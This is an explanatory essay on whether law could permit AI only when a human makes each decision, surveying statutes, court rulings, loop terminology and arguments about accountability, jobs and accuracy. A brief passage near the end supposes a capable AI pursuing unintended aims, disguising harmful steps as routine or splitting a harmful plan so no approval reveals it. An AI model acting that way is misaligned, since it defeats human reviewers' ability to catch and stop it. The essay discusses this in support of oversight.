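# Whether human-AI collaboration can be mandated as the only permitted form of AI use

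## What would a rule allowing AI only alongside a human forbid?

A collaboration-only rule is a law or norm that permits artificial intelligence (AI) only where a human takes part and makes the decision. It forbids AI that decides or acts without a human approving the particular case. A hospital could use software that reads scans, and a court could use software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, so long as a doctor or a judge decided each case. Lawmakers have so far written such rules for particular uses. Several American states have one for refusals of health insurance cover, and the European Union's AI Act has one for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. A rule covering every use of AI exists mainly as an ideal.

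A collaboration-only rule forbids a hospital only from letting AI make the final decision without a human. Unlike a ban on AI, it lets the hospital keep the software, and it doesn't limit how much of the work the software does or how good it becomes.

A general requirement for human oversight is weaker than a collaboration-only rule, and the AI Act contains both. The first four paragraphs of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's provision on oversight, require developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can monitor them, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system with a stop button. A system could meet these requirements while deciding thousands of cases that nobody approves. The fifth paragraph is a small collaboration-only rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it,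 although EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, migration and border work.

### From advice to supervision, in one insurance claim

Health insurers often require a doctor to get approval, known as prior authorization, before a patient receives certain care. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 37% of large American insurers reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. According to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF, AI systems can help insurers make coverage decisions, often with no human involved.

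Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to pay for a scan of a patient's back. The insurer's policy covers the scan after six weeks of physiotherapy, and the patient has done five.

When AI is an adviser, it gathers the records and points out the missing week. A physician employed by the insurer reads the file, considers whether one week matters for this patient, and writes the decision.

The software can also draft the refusal, which the physician then approves, changes or rejects. The review may take only a few seconds, but no letter goes out until the physician acts.

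Under a veto arrangement, the software sends the refusal automatically at a set time, say five o'clock, unless the physician stops it first. The physician might read every draft as carefully as before on a quiet day, but the refusals still go out when the physician is ill.

Finally, the software may decide each request immediately, without human review. A medical director sets its criteria in advance and each month checks the share of requests it refused and the share of refusals that patients overturned on appeal. If the figures for back scans look wrong, the director changes the criteria for future patients, but the patient with five weeks of physiotherapy has already been refused.

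These positions are usually described by where the human stands relative to a loop. A human in the loop approves each decision, as the physician does when working from advice or from a draft. A human on the loop watches and can step in, as under the veto. A human over the loop only sets goals and reviews overall results, as the medical director does. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI allow all three as ways to achieve oversight (they call the third "human-in-command"), but a collaboration-only rule allows only the first.

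*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the clearest account of why the line falls there. It replaces the loop metaphor with the question of whether an output could come about without the human. When a human is in the loop, the process cannot finish until that person contributes something. A human on the loop can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. On the influential scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer acts "if the human approves" at level 5 and allows the human a limited time to veto at level 6. These levels are adjacent on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between them. In practice, a collaboration-only rule would permit an arrangement if the claim stays undecided when the human does nothing, and forbid it if the patient gets an answer anyway.

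Baum and Laux's test counts any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine, so a physician who clicks "approve" on five hundred drafts without reading them is still in the loop. Baum and Laux accept this and add that an attentive person with a veto may protect people better than a perfunctory approver. But a collaboration-only rule requires the human to make the decision, and a gate alone cannot guarantee that. The rule must therefore require both a sign-off and a decision actually made by the human, and an inspector can easily check only the sign-off.

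Writing "human in the loop" into a statute doesn't settle much either, because people use the phrase so loosely. *AI in the Loop* (2022), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), observed that practitioners often use it for a system that runs with minimal human influence and perhaps consults someone occasionally. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that indiscriminate use of the phrase helps writers put a system in the best possible light, much as greenwashing does for a polluting product.

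### What a drafter has to decide

A rule requiring a human must specify which uses it covers, what the human must do, and who is qualified to do it. Two such rules can differ greatly depending on these choices.

Even within one insurer, the drafter must decide which decisions the rule covers. Insurers approve most prior authorization requests, and Mello and colleagues consider the clearly allowable ones well suited to automation, since that would shorten waits and free reviewers for harder files. State laws that require a human generally require one for refusals. A rule covering every decision would also prevent software from approving requests on its own. A patient who has had seven weeks of physiotherapy and plainly qualifies would have to wait for a person to confirm it. The drafter must also define AI. Insurers have long used simple decision trees to approve treatment, as KFF notes, and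 a rule that counted these as AI would forbid practices much older than the current concern about it.

The rule would also have to define what counts as one decision. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for the lane change and on the loop for the route, but can at most adjust the braking settings beforehand. In the insurer's office, the software might choose which files the physician sees first and write the summary at the top of each. A rule that covers only the final refusal would leave both tasks to the software.

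The weakest wording on the human's role is that AI may not be the *sole* basis for a decision. Read literally, this might require no more than a click. California's privacy regulation, which uses human involvement to decide which systems it covers, sets a higher bar. As the law firm Faegre Drinker quotes it, the reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Mello and colleagues would go further for complex insurance requests. They worry that an AI-written summary gives the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer, so they want a medical professional to assess such requests without an AI summary.

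The drafter should also say whether the human must review cases one at a time. In a federal case that KFF describes, the US Department of Labor alleged that a claims administrator had denied claims automatically and in bulk, without evaluating medical need individually. The case ended in a settlement. Having a physician sign each batch would have added an approval step without any judgment about a particular patient.

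The rule would also need to specify who the human must be, because otherwise a temporary worker with a login would satisfy it. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), California's insurance statute reserves the final decision on medical necessity to a licensed physician or other licensed provider competent in the specific clinical issue. Illinois requires a "clinical peer". There is no licence for recognising faces, so the AI Act requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

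### One rule for everything, or one for each field

A rule for a single sector such as medicine can answer all three questions in a paragraph, because medicine already has licences, files and a recognisable moment of refusal. A universal rule needs wording that fits a radiologist, a bank's fraud filter and a car's brakes. It can require "a human" of any description, which is close to requiring nothing, or it can define competence field by field, which makes it a set of sector rules with a common preamble.

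A universal collaboration-only rule would also need exceptions. Read literally, it forbids automatic emergency braking, which works because it does not wait for the driver. Even people sympathetic to the ideal allow some exceptions. In the Stanford HAI piece, Russ Altman, then an associate director of the institute, said that human control should be the default and that people should use autonomous systems "only rarely under special circumstances". That is reasonable enough as a norm for designers, but as a law it would leave nearly everything to whoever decides which circumstances are special.

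A rule requiring a human, whether universal or partial, differs from ordinary caution because it has no end date. Most of the practitioners interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) keep a human in the loop today, and many expect to move to on-the-loop supervision as their confidence in the systems grows. One, from the energy industry, spoke of being able to "incrementally release the human". The exception was a practitioner working on defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions and so rules out on-the-loop use however capable the system becomes.

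### Augmentation and synergy

Whether keeping the human worsens results depends on what one compares the team with. Let H, A and T be the scores of the human alone, the AI alone and the human working with the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, in which the team does better than the human alone (T > H), from synergy, in which the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone (T > max(H, A)).

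Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physician reviewing 100 insurance claims gets 70 right alone, software gets 85 right alone, and the physician using the software gets 80 right. There is augmentation, because the physician gets ten more claims right with the software, but no synergy, because the team gets five fewer right than the software alone.

In experiments, adding a human to an AI has both lowered and raised accuracy. In one that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the researchers who ran that experiment used the same design for identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

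A collaboration-only rule forbids the insurer from using the software alone, which scored 85, and leaves it to choose between the physician alone, at 70, and the physician with the software, at 80. The rule looks like a success compared with the physician working alone, but it gives up five correct decisions in every hundred compared with the software alone, so its defenders need a reason other than accuracy. With the bird scores, the rule doesn't reduce accuracy, though it may still cost money, since a team is usually more expensive to run than software alone. The rule only changes behaviour where someone would otherwise prefer the AI by itself, because it is better or cheaper.

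Much of the research cannot be used to distinguish these situations because it does not compare human-AI teams with the AI alone. That comparison matters most for a collaboration-only rule. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons of people with and without generative AI, and only 171 came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

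The ideal behind such rules, augmentation, is an old one. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He described an architect working at a screen with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect tries out layouts on a hillside, and the clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every choice. Engelbart had little reason to ask how the clerk would do alone, since no computer in 1962 could have designed the building.

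Two years earlier, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) wanted people to set the goals and judge the results while machines did the routine work. He expected the partnership to outthink any human alone. He also thought it was probably temporary, because machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered their own domain. The partnership might last 10 years or 500.

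## Which laws, contracts and company rules already require a human to decide?

Several of the newest rules that require a human to decide have not yet taken effect. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed three of them on 30 September 2026 and vetoed a fourth.

### Firing, legal work and nursing in California

From 1 July 2027, SB 947, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", will forbid employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). Such systems include software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgment. An employer that relies "primarily" on the output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

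Suppose a warehouse's software scores packers on speed and recommends dismissing one whose score has dropped. A manager must check the recommendation. The manager may read appraisals or interview witnesses, but the statute also allows a check against the data that produced the score. If the packer was slow because a conveyor had broken, that data would show the same slow week, and the manager could corroborate the dismissal in good faith. The statute requires only that "a human" do the check, and doesn't require any training or authority.

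The statute also does not define "primarily". National Law Review (2026), a legal news site, expects litigation over the missing definition. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026), agrees, and adds that approving the machine's decision without judging it will not satisfy the statute. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several does not need corroboration. But once someone shows that the employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that the score was only one factor.

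The penalty is $500 per violation, and only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring a case. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue. They also cut "deactivation" (shutting a driver or courier out of an app), though the word remains once in the clause on the burden of proof. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). He objected that it burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported.

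SB 574, which covers lawyers and arbitrators, bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Lawyers may use it for assistance but must take reasonable steps to verify what it produces, disclose its use to the court, and personally verify every citation in a filing. The act doesn't define how much assistance amounts to delegation, so a lawyer who has AI write a whole brief, then checks and signs it, has arguably not delegated the practice of law.

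Arbitrators, who decide disputes privately in place of a court, face a stricter rule that bars them from delegating "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), a law firm's note on an early version, concluded that the bill would keep the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator out of California cases. That system drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then reviews and issues. California's rule is therefore stricter than a collaboration-only rule, which would permit this arrangement because no award exists until the human acts.

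AB 1979 covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), forbids them to use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed professionals. It also forbids them to use AI to direct unlicensed staff in such work, so a clinic can't have an assistant carry out a nurse's assessment on the software's instructions. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed it because they thought its definition of AI was too broad, according to KALW's local radio report *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026).

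The bill became weaker before it passed. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) summarises the April version, which barred clinical decisions based solely on software's output and required professionals to exercise independent judgment when approving a decision. The final act requires only "reasonable steps" to ensure that professionals keep the ability to exercise that judgment. A clinic could therefore comply even if its nurses never used their ability to disagree with the software.

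Newsom vetoed AB 2575. The version passed by both houses, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against a health worker solely for overriding clinical software or relying on it. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that they weren't liable because a nurse failed to override the software. California now requires clinics to leave room for professional judgment, but nurses who use that judgment don't have the new protection their unions wanted.

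### How the wording changes the duty

In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026), Mishal Khan, who tracks American bills on work and technology, sorted human-in-the-loop provisions into four types. Their wording ranged from "involvement" and "oversight" to a ban on using software for named tasks.

| Type | What the human has to do | Examples and their status |
|---|---|---|
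| Simple review | Take some part, often left vague | Virginia HB 1642 (law, 2025): "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. Kentucky SB 4 (law, 2025): review by public bodies depends on the risk or the use |
| Worker in command | Control the tool, with a right to reject, modify or override it | California AB 2575 (vetoed). California SB 1011, on utility infrastructure (inactive). Federal Right to Override Act, for health workers (a 2025 bill) |
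| Heavier weight on human evaluation | Check the output against evidence about the person | California SB 947 (signed). Washington SB 5956, on school discipline (a 2026 bill) |
| Protected tasks | Do the task, because software may not | Texas SB 815 (law, 2025). Illinois SB 3702, on nursing assessments and triage (a 2026 bill) |

AB 1979 belongs with the protected tasks. Khan placed SB 947 in the third row because she thought reviewers would compile their own evidence, but the enacted text is weaker, since reviewers may rely on the employer's own data. The worker-in-command bills, which most clearly put the human in charge, have fared worst. California's senators moved SB 1011 to the inactive file in May (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026), and Khan notes that only the original version of a New York bill gave journalists control over AI-generated content.

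Washington's SB 5395, passed in 2026, requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health insurance benefit. In the earlier example, where the insurer covers a back scan after six weeks of physiotherapy and the patient has done five, the software could therefore write the refusal and the physician could agree with it in seconds.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgment. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether software or a colleague. Signing a batch of refusals would break this rule, but the director could still agree with a drafted refusal after reading the file.

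Texas has gone further with SB 815, which Khan describes as an outright ban on using algorithms to deny benefits. Its text forbids a reviewer to use an automated system to make a refusal, even in part, but allows such systems for administrative support and fraud detection. Software may presumably collect the patient's records, but it's unclear whether pointing out the missing week of physiotherapy is administrative support or part of the refusal. On the stricter reading, Texas forbids human-AI collaboration on this decision, and a physician has to find the missing week without software.

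Rhode Island's S 2197, also passed in 2026, takes the form of a collaboration-only rule for mental health care. It allows AI to support the delivery of that care but not to replace therapeutic functions.

### Colorado gives a human to those who ask

Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing a broader AI law that had never taken effect. The new act applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the act does not cover state and local governments or most organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

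A lender in Colorado may still let software turn down a loan application with nobody involved. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the lender must then provide a human review only if the applicant requests one, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Applicants can't opt out of automated decisions beforehand, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026).

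Yet the act has one of the most careful definitions of what the reviewer must do. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and may not "default to the system output". This would be a good standard for a collaboration-only rule, but Colorado applies it only to appeals. The draft rules of August 2026 also barred reviewers from using automated decision technology during the review, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), though the state revised the draft in October.

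Colorado adopted its final rules on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company can refuse a review by weighing factors such as the potential harm to the consumer against the cost, but it must support the refusal with specific evidence. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs and that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding.

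For now the attorney general can't enforce the act. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's original law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. Under a court order that both sides accepted, enforcement must wait until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). According to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the order covers any violation during the waiting period, so a company that ignores a request for review in January may never face state enforcement for it.

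California's privacy regulation, whose deadline for existing systems is also 1 January 2027, doesn't cover systems whose outputs get meaningful human review. ZwillGen, another law firm, finds no such blanket exclusion in Colorado's act. The California regulation therefore encourages human review without requiring it, since a company can either add a qualified reviewer or let its software run alone and take on duties such as notices and opt-outs.

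### Europe: when a score is already the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains a much broader rule. The rule replaced a similar one in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A bank that relies on an exception is in much the same position as a lender in Colorado, with software deciding first and a human available afterwards.

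The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have a person sign off on the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency answered only in general terms, arguing that it merely supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

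The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If the judges had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the applicant would have had nobody to question about the refusal, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which knew how the score arose, hadn't refused the loan.

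This reaches further than a ban on sole reliance usually does. Article 22 can still apply when a bank employee approves every refusal, if those approvals merely follow the score. The court didn't say how often a lender must depart from scores to avoid Article 22, so "draws strongly" is unclear in the same way as California's "primarily". SB 947 binds the employer that uses the software, while the SCHUFA ruling can bind the company that made the score.

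Most of the AI Act's human-oversight duties do not apply yet. Article 14, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, was due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The requirement that two people confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it has also moved to December 2027. Since February 2025, a narrower rule has barred decisions with adverse legal effects that are based solely on the output of live facial recognition used by police in public.

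### Contracts, company policies and armies

Unions have negotiated some rules that legislators have not passed. The contract between the International Longshoremen's Association and employers at ports on the US East and Gulf coasts, which runs to 2030, bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without any human interaction. It still allows semi-automated cranes and does not require a person to approve each movement, so a crane could stack containers by itself for much of its cycle. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios doesn't treat text written by AI as a writer's work. It lets writers use AI if the studio consents and bars studios from forcing them to.

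Union contracts can also weaken a law. SB 947 doesn't apply where a union contract explicitly waives it and provides protection from algorithmic management. A union can therefore trade the check the law requires for protections it thinks suit its members better, and employers have a reason to bargain for the waiver.

AI companies impose rules on their customers too. The usage policies that OpenAI published in October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These include employment, housing, credit, insurance, medicine, law, education, migration and policing, a longer list than in any American statute described here. But the policy is a term of service that OpenAI can rewrite, and people wronged by a customer's software can't enforce it.

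Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets rules for models rather than customers. According to *THE Journal* that month, it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model could follow all these principles while working all day without anyone approving its decisions. The draft therefore requires that humans be able to intervene, but not that they make the decisions, as a collaboration-only rule would.

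Governments have been similarly loose about weapons. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each strike. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their affirmation is close to a collaboration-only rule for that one decision, but it is a political statement with no inspections or penalties.

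Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Even in a written agreement, "involved" would be weak wording, for the same reason it is weak in Virginia's law.

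### Permission for AI to act alone

Regulators have meanwhile allowed unaided AI, which decides or acts with no human approving the particular case, in places where the law used to assume a person was in control. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Two months later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo kept growing, and *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that it was giving more than half a million rides a week, even though California had just barred its cars from freeways. The state requires a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator, so a human is on the loop, but nobody approves individual turns or lane changes.

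Medicine has moved more cautiously. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the software can renew without a doctor's approval. The pilot excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. H.R. 238, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorises it and the federal drug regulator has approved the system.

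Utah's arrangement requires human approval only for a trial period, whereas a permanent collaboration-only rule would always require it. A Californian clinic that let software renew prescriptions in this way would probably break AB 1979, though Utah allows it, because California law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals.

Britain relaxed its general rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the country's inherited version of Article 22. The new version allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, provided people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

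### The nearest thing to a collaboration-only rule

AB 1979 probably comes nearest to making human-AI collaboration the only permitted form of AI use. It lets a clinic use AI in any clinical task but forbids the software to perform tasks reserved for licensed professionals on its own. A diagnosis that only a licensed person may make should not be made until that person acts, which is how Baum and Laux distinguish a human in the loop from one who merely watches. AB 1979 also covers favourable decisions, whereas the insurance laws cover only refusals. Arizona's law requires more of the individual reviewer, but only when an insurer refuses.

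The act is still far from the ideal. It applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices in one state, and its restriction doesn't name companies that sell medical chatbots directly to patients. It doesn't define "independently", so a hospital might argue that a doctor who signs a hundred outputs at once has kept the software from acting independently. Regulators can discipline physicians who break it and seek injunctions against unlicensed practice, but the act sets no fine of its own.

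The act also takes its list of protected functions from other laws. If California decided that renewing a prescription no longer needed a licence, AB 1979 would stop protecting that task, even if no one amended the act.

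## What are the arguments for and against requiring a human?

People support collaboration-only rules for different reasons. A nurses' union may want to protect its members' work, a patient may want somebody to complain to, and a safety researcher may worry about software that pursues the wrong goal. Only some of these reasons weaken once software makes better decisions than people do.

### Someone to answer for the decision

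One argument for legally requiring a human to decide is that when software decides alone, the people it harms have nobody to hold responsible. Whoever makes a harmful decision owes the person it harmed an explanation, and sometimes compensation. Software can't owe anybody anything, since it has no money and no licence to lose.

The weak step in this argument is inferring that nobody is responsible for a decision because nobody approved it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, although no employee had approved the chatbot's answer. A legislature could likewise make an insurer liable for every wrongful refusal, however the insurer reached it. That would often serve the patient better than holding a named physician responsible, because the insurer has more money and more control over the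 software.

Neither liability nor a signature gives the patient an explanation, though. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes how Nevada planned to use AI for rulings on unemployment benefits. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend a decision on the claim and supply the analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. If the referee revised it, the state agency would investigate the discrepancy. The agency hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes.

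A Nevada claimant could therefore name the referee who refused the benefit. But nobody can work through a contested hearing in five minutes, so the referee could do little more than repeat the software's reasons. The plan also made disagreeing with the software more trouble than agreeing with it. If the law requires a human so that somebody can explain the decision, it has to require more than a signature. A signature alone may only leave the referee taking the blame for a mistake they had no real chance to catch.

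### A claim to be judged by a person

Some people would object to a machine's decision even if nobody could fault the result. They think a decision that changes someone's life should come from somebody who can listen to that person and understand what is at stake. Because they believe software can't do this, they conclude that people have a right to a human decision.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) argues that this right has content only if a human must exercise judgment after the software has classified the particular person. People build the software and choose its data, so every machine decision already has a human element. A collaboration-only rule also requires human judgment after the classification. Huq looked for a general reason to require it at that point and found none.

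Accuracy isn't a reason to require a human, at least for predictions that both people and software can make. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases in which about 20% of the defendants judges released offended again. The researchers estimated that relying on software could cut this to 10%, though critics doubt that anyone can predict an individual's violence. In 2018, after pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look found far fewer.

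A person might want to take part in a decision whether or not it changes the outcome. Huq suggests checking whether the law already protects that interest in comparable decisions. If it doesn't, and few people mind, the interest probably can't support a new right.

Another complaint is that software judges people by what similar people have done. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, while a friend walking past sees that it is. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was unlucky, but the friend's eyesight was probably at fault. Only the friend's belief depends on what was on the screen. Punishing people on statistical evidence like the owner's wouldn't deter anybody, because their own conduct wouldn't affect their odds of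 being punished. Huq accepts the distinction but replies that governments mostly use such software to make predictions, not to establish what someone did, and that human officials also rely on generalisations.

Catherine Taylor's case is the hardest for Huq. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. But she needed someone to review her case after the refusal, and a law can provide that without putting a human into every decision. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. This would cost far less than reviewing every case, though it helps only people who know they can complain and have the energy to do it.

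Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, and would keep machines out of decisions with an ethical element, which covers much of what courts do. But Huq's reason was technical, since in 2020 there was no sign that software could make such decisions. Language models now write moral and legal arguments on request, so Huq's boundary depends on how good those arguments are. Solove and Matsumi's objection could hold even if the arguments were excellent.

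The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, expects that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to demands for AI ones. That would weaken the case for a new right to a human decision, since broad political support is one of the justifications advocates have used for new human rights in the past (Shany, 2023). The claim to a human decision-maker seems strongest where a decision expresses blame or mercy, as in criminal sentencing, and much weaker for a back scan, where the patient mostly wants the right answer.

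### Errors that every copy repeats

Software that misreads an insurer's policy harms patients at every insurer that uses it, whereas a physician who makes the same mistake harms only the patients whose files that physician handles. Companies also share models. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) cites a survey of about 100 large companies in which 94% used existing foundation models, general-purpose models that a company can adapt, and only 6% were building their own. People and software make different mistakes, so a person who checks each case should stop some of the software's repeated errors.

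But a person who sees one file at a time is badly placed to notice a pattern. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 2% of valid requests because it misreads one clause. A physician who sees such a refusal every few days may think each one is a close call. An auditor who rechecked 1,000 valid requests at random would expect to find about 20 of these refusals, all with the same cause. Huq also suggests frequent audits, but to guard against people relying on software too complacently. An audit, however, finds the error only after it has harmed some patients. Human approval beforehand is therefore most useful where nobody can undo the harm, as with surgery or a missile strike.

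A human might also stop AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. If the AI can't act until a person approves, that person has a chance to refuse. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, argues more generally that the risks to people grow as they give AI agents more control. One of its examples is from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

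Those people had other warning systems to compare. Someone approving an AI system's proposal often has only the system's own account of it, and a more capable system could more easily make a harmful step look routine. A harmful plan could also consist of a thousand harmless steps, so no single approval would reveal it. Requiring approval still slows such a plan down and leaves a record of who approved what, but it protects people much better when the reviewer has an independent source of information.

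### Jobs and bargaining power

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known argument about work in *The Turing Trap* (2022). When AI enables people to do things they couldn't do before, employers still need them and they can bargain for a share of the gains, but when AI copies what people already do, employers can replace them, and workers lose economic and political power. A law that keeps humans necessary would therefore protect workers' bargaining power.

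Brynjolfsson did not draw that last conclusion. In a footnote, he preferred training and tax incentives to mandating or prohibiting technologies. In Stanford HAI's *A Human-Centered Approach to the AI Revolution* (2022), he and fellow economist Michael Spence blame public policy, including a tax system that favours companies that install machines over those that hire people.

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb replied in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that one worker's automation can be another's augmentation. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets for a test called the Knowledge. Free digital maps made that skill far less valuable, and drivers' wages fell. But the same maps let almost anyone with a car do the job. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as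 many people drove for Uber alone.

Their model describes a job with two tasks, only one of which needs a scarce skill. For example, a skilled worker who does both might produce and earn 1 a day, while unskilled workers earn 0.8 elsewhere. If AI takes over the skilled task, a worker of either kind can spend the whole day on the other task. That would double output to 2, but splitting the job wastes a quarter of it, leaving 1.5. The AI costs 0.6, so the worker keeps 0.9. Each skilled worker loses 0.1 and each unskilled worker gains 0.1, so total pay rises if there are two unskilled workers for each skilled one. If everyone already had the skill, everyone's pay would fall, as in Brynjolfsson's trap.

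A collaboration-only rule would not have helped the London drivers, because a human still drives the car and can ignore the map. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine a similar case in aircraft maintenance, where a tool watches through a camera on the worker's hard hat and gives instructions so clear that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow them. A human does all the physical work, but the mechanic's training has lost its value. They contrast this tool with an assistant that suggests tests and procedures to a trained technician, who can then do more.

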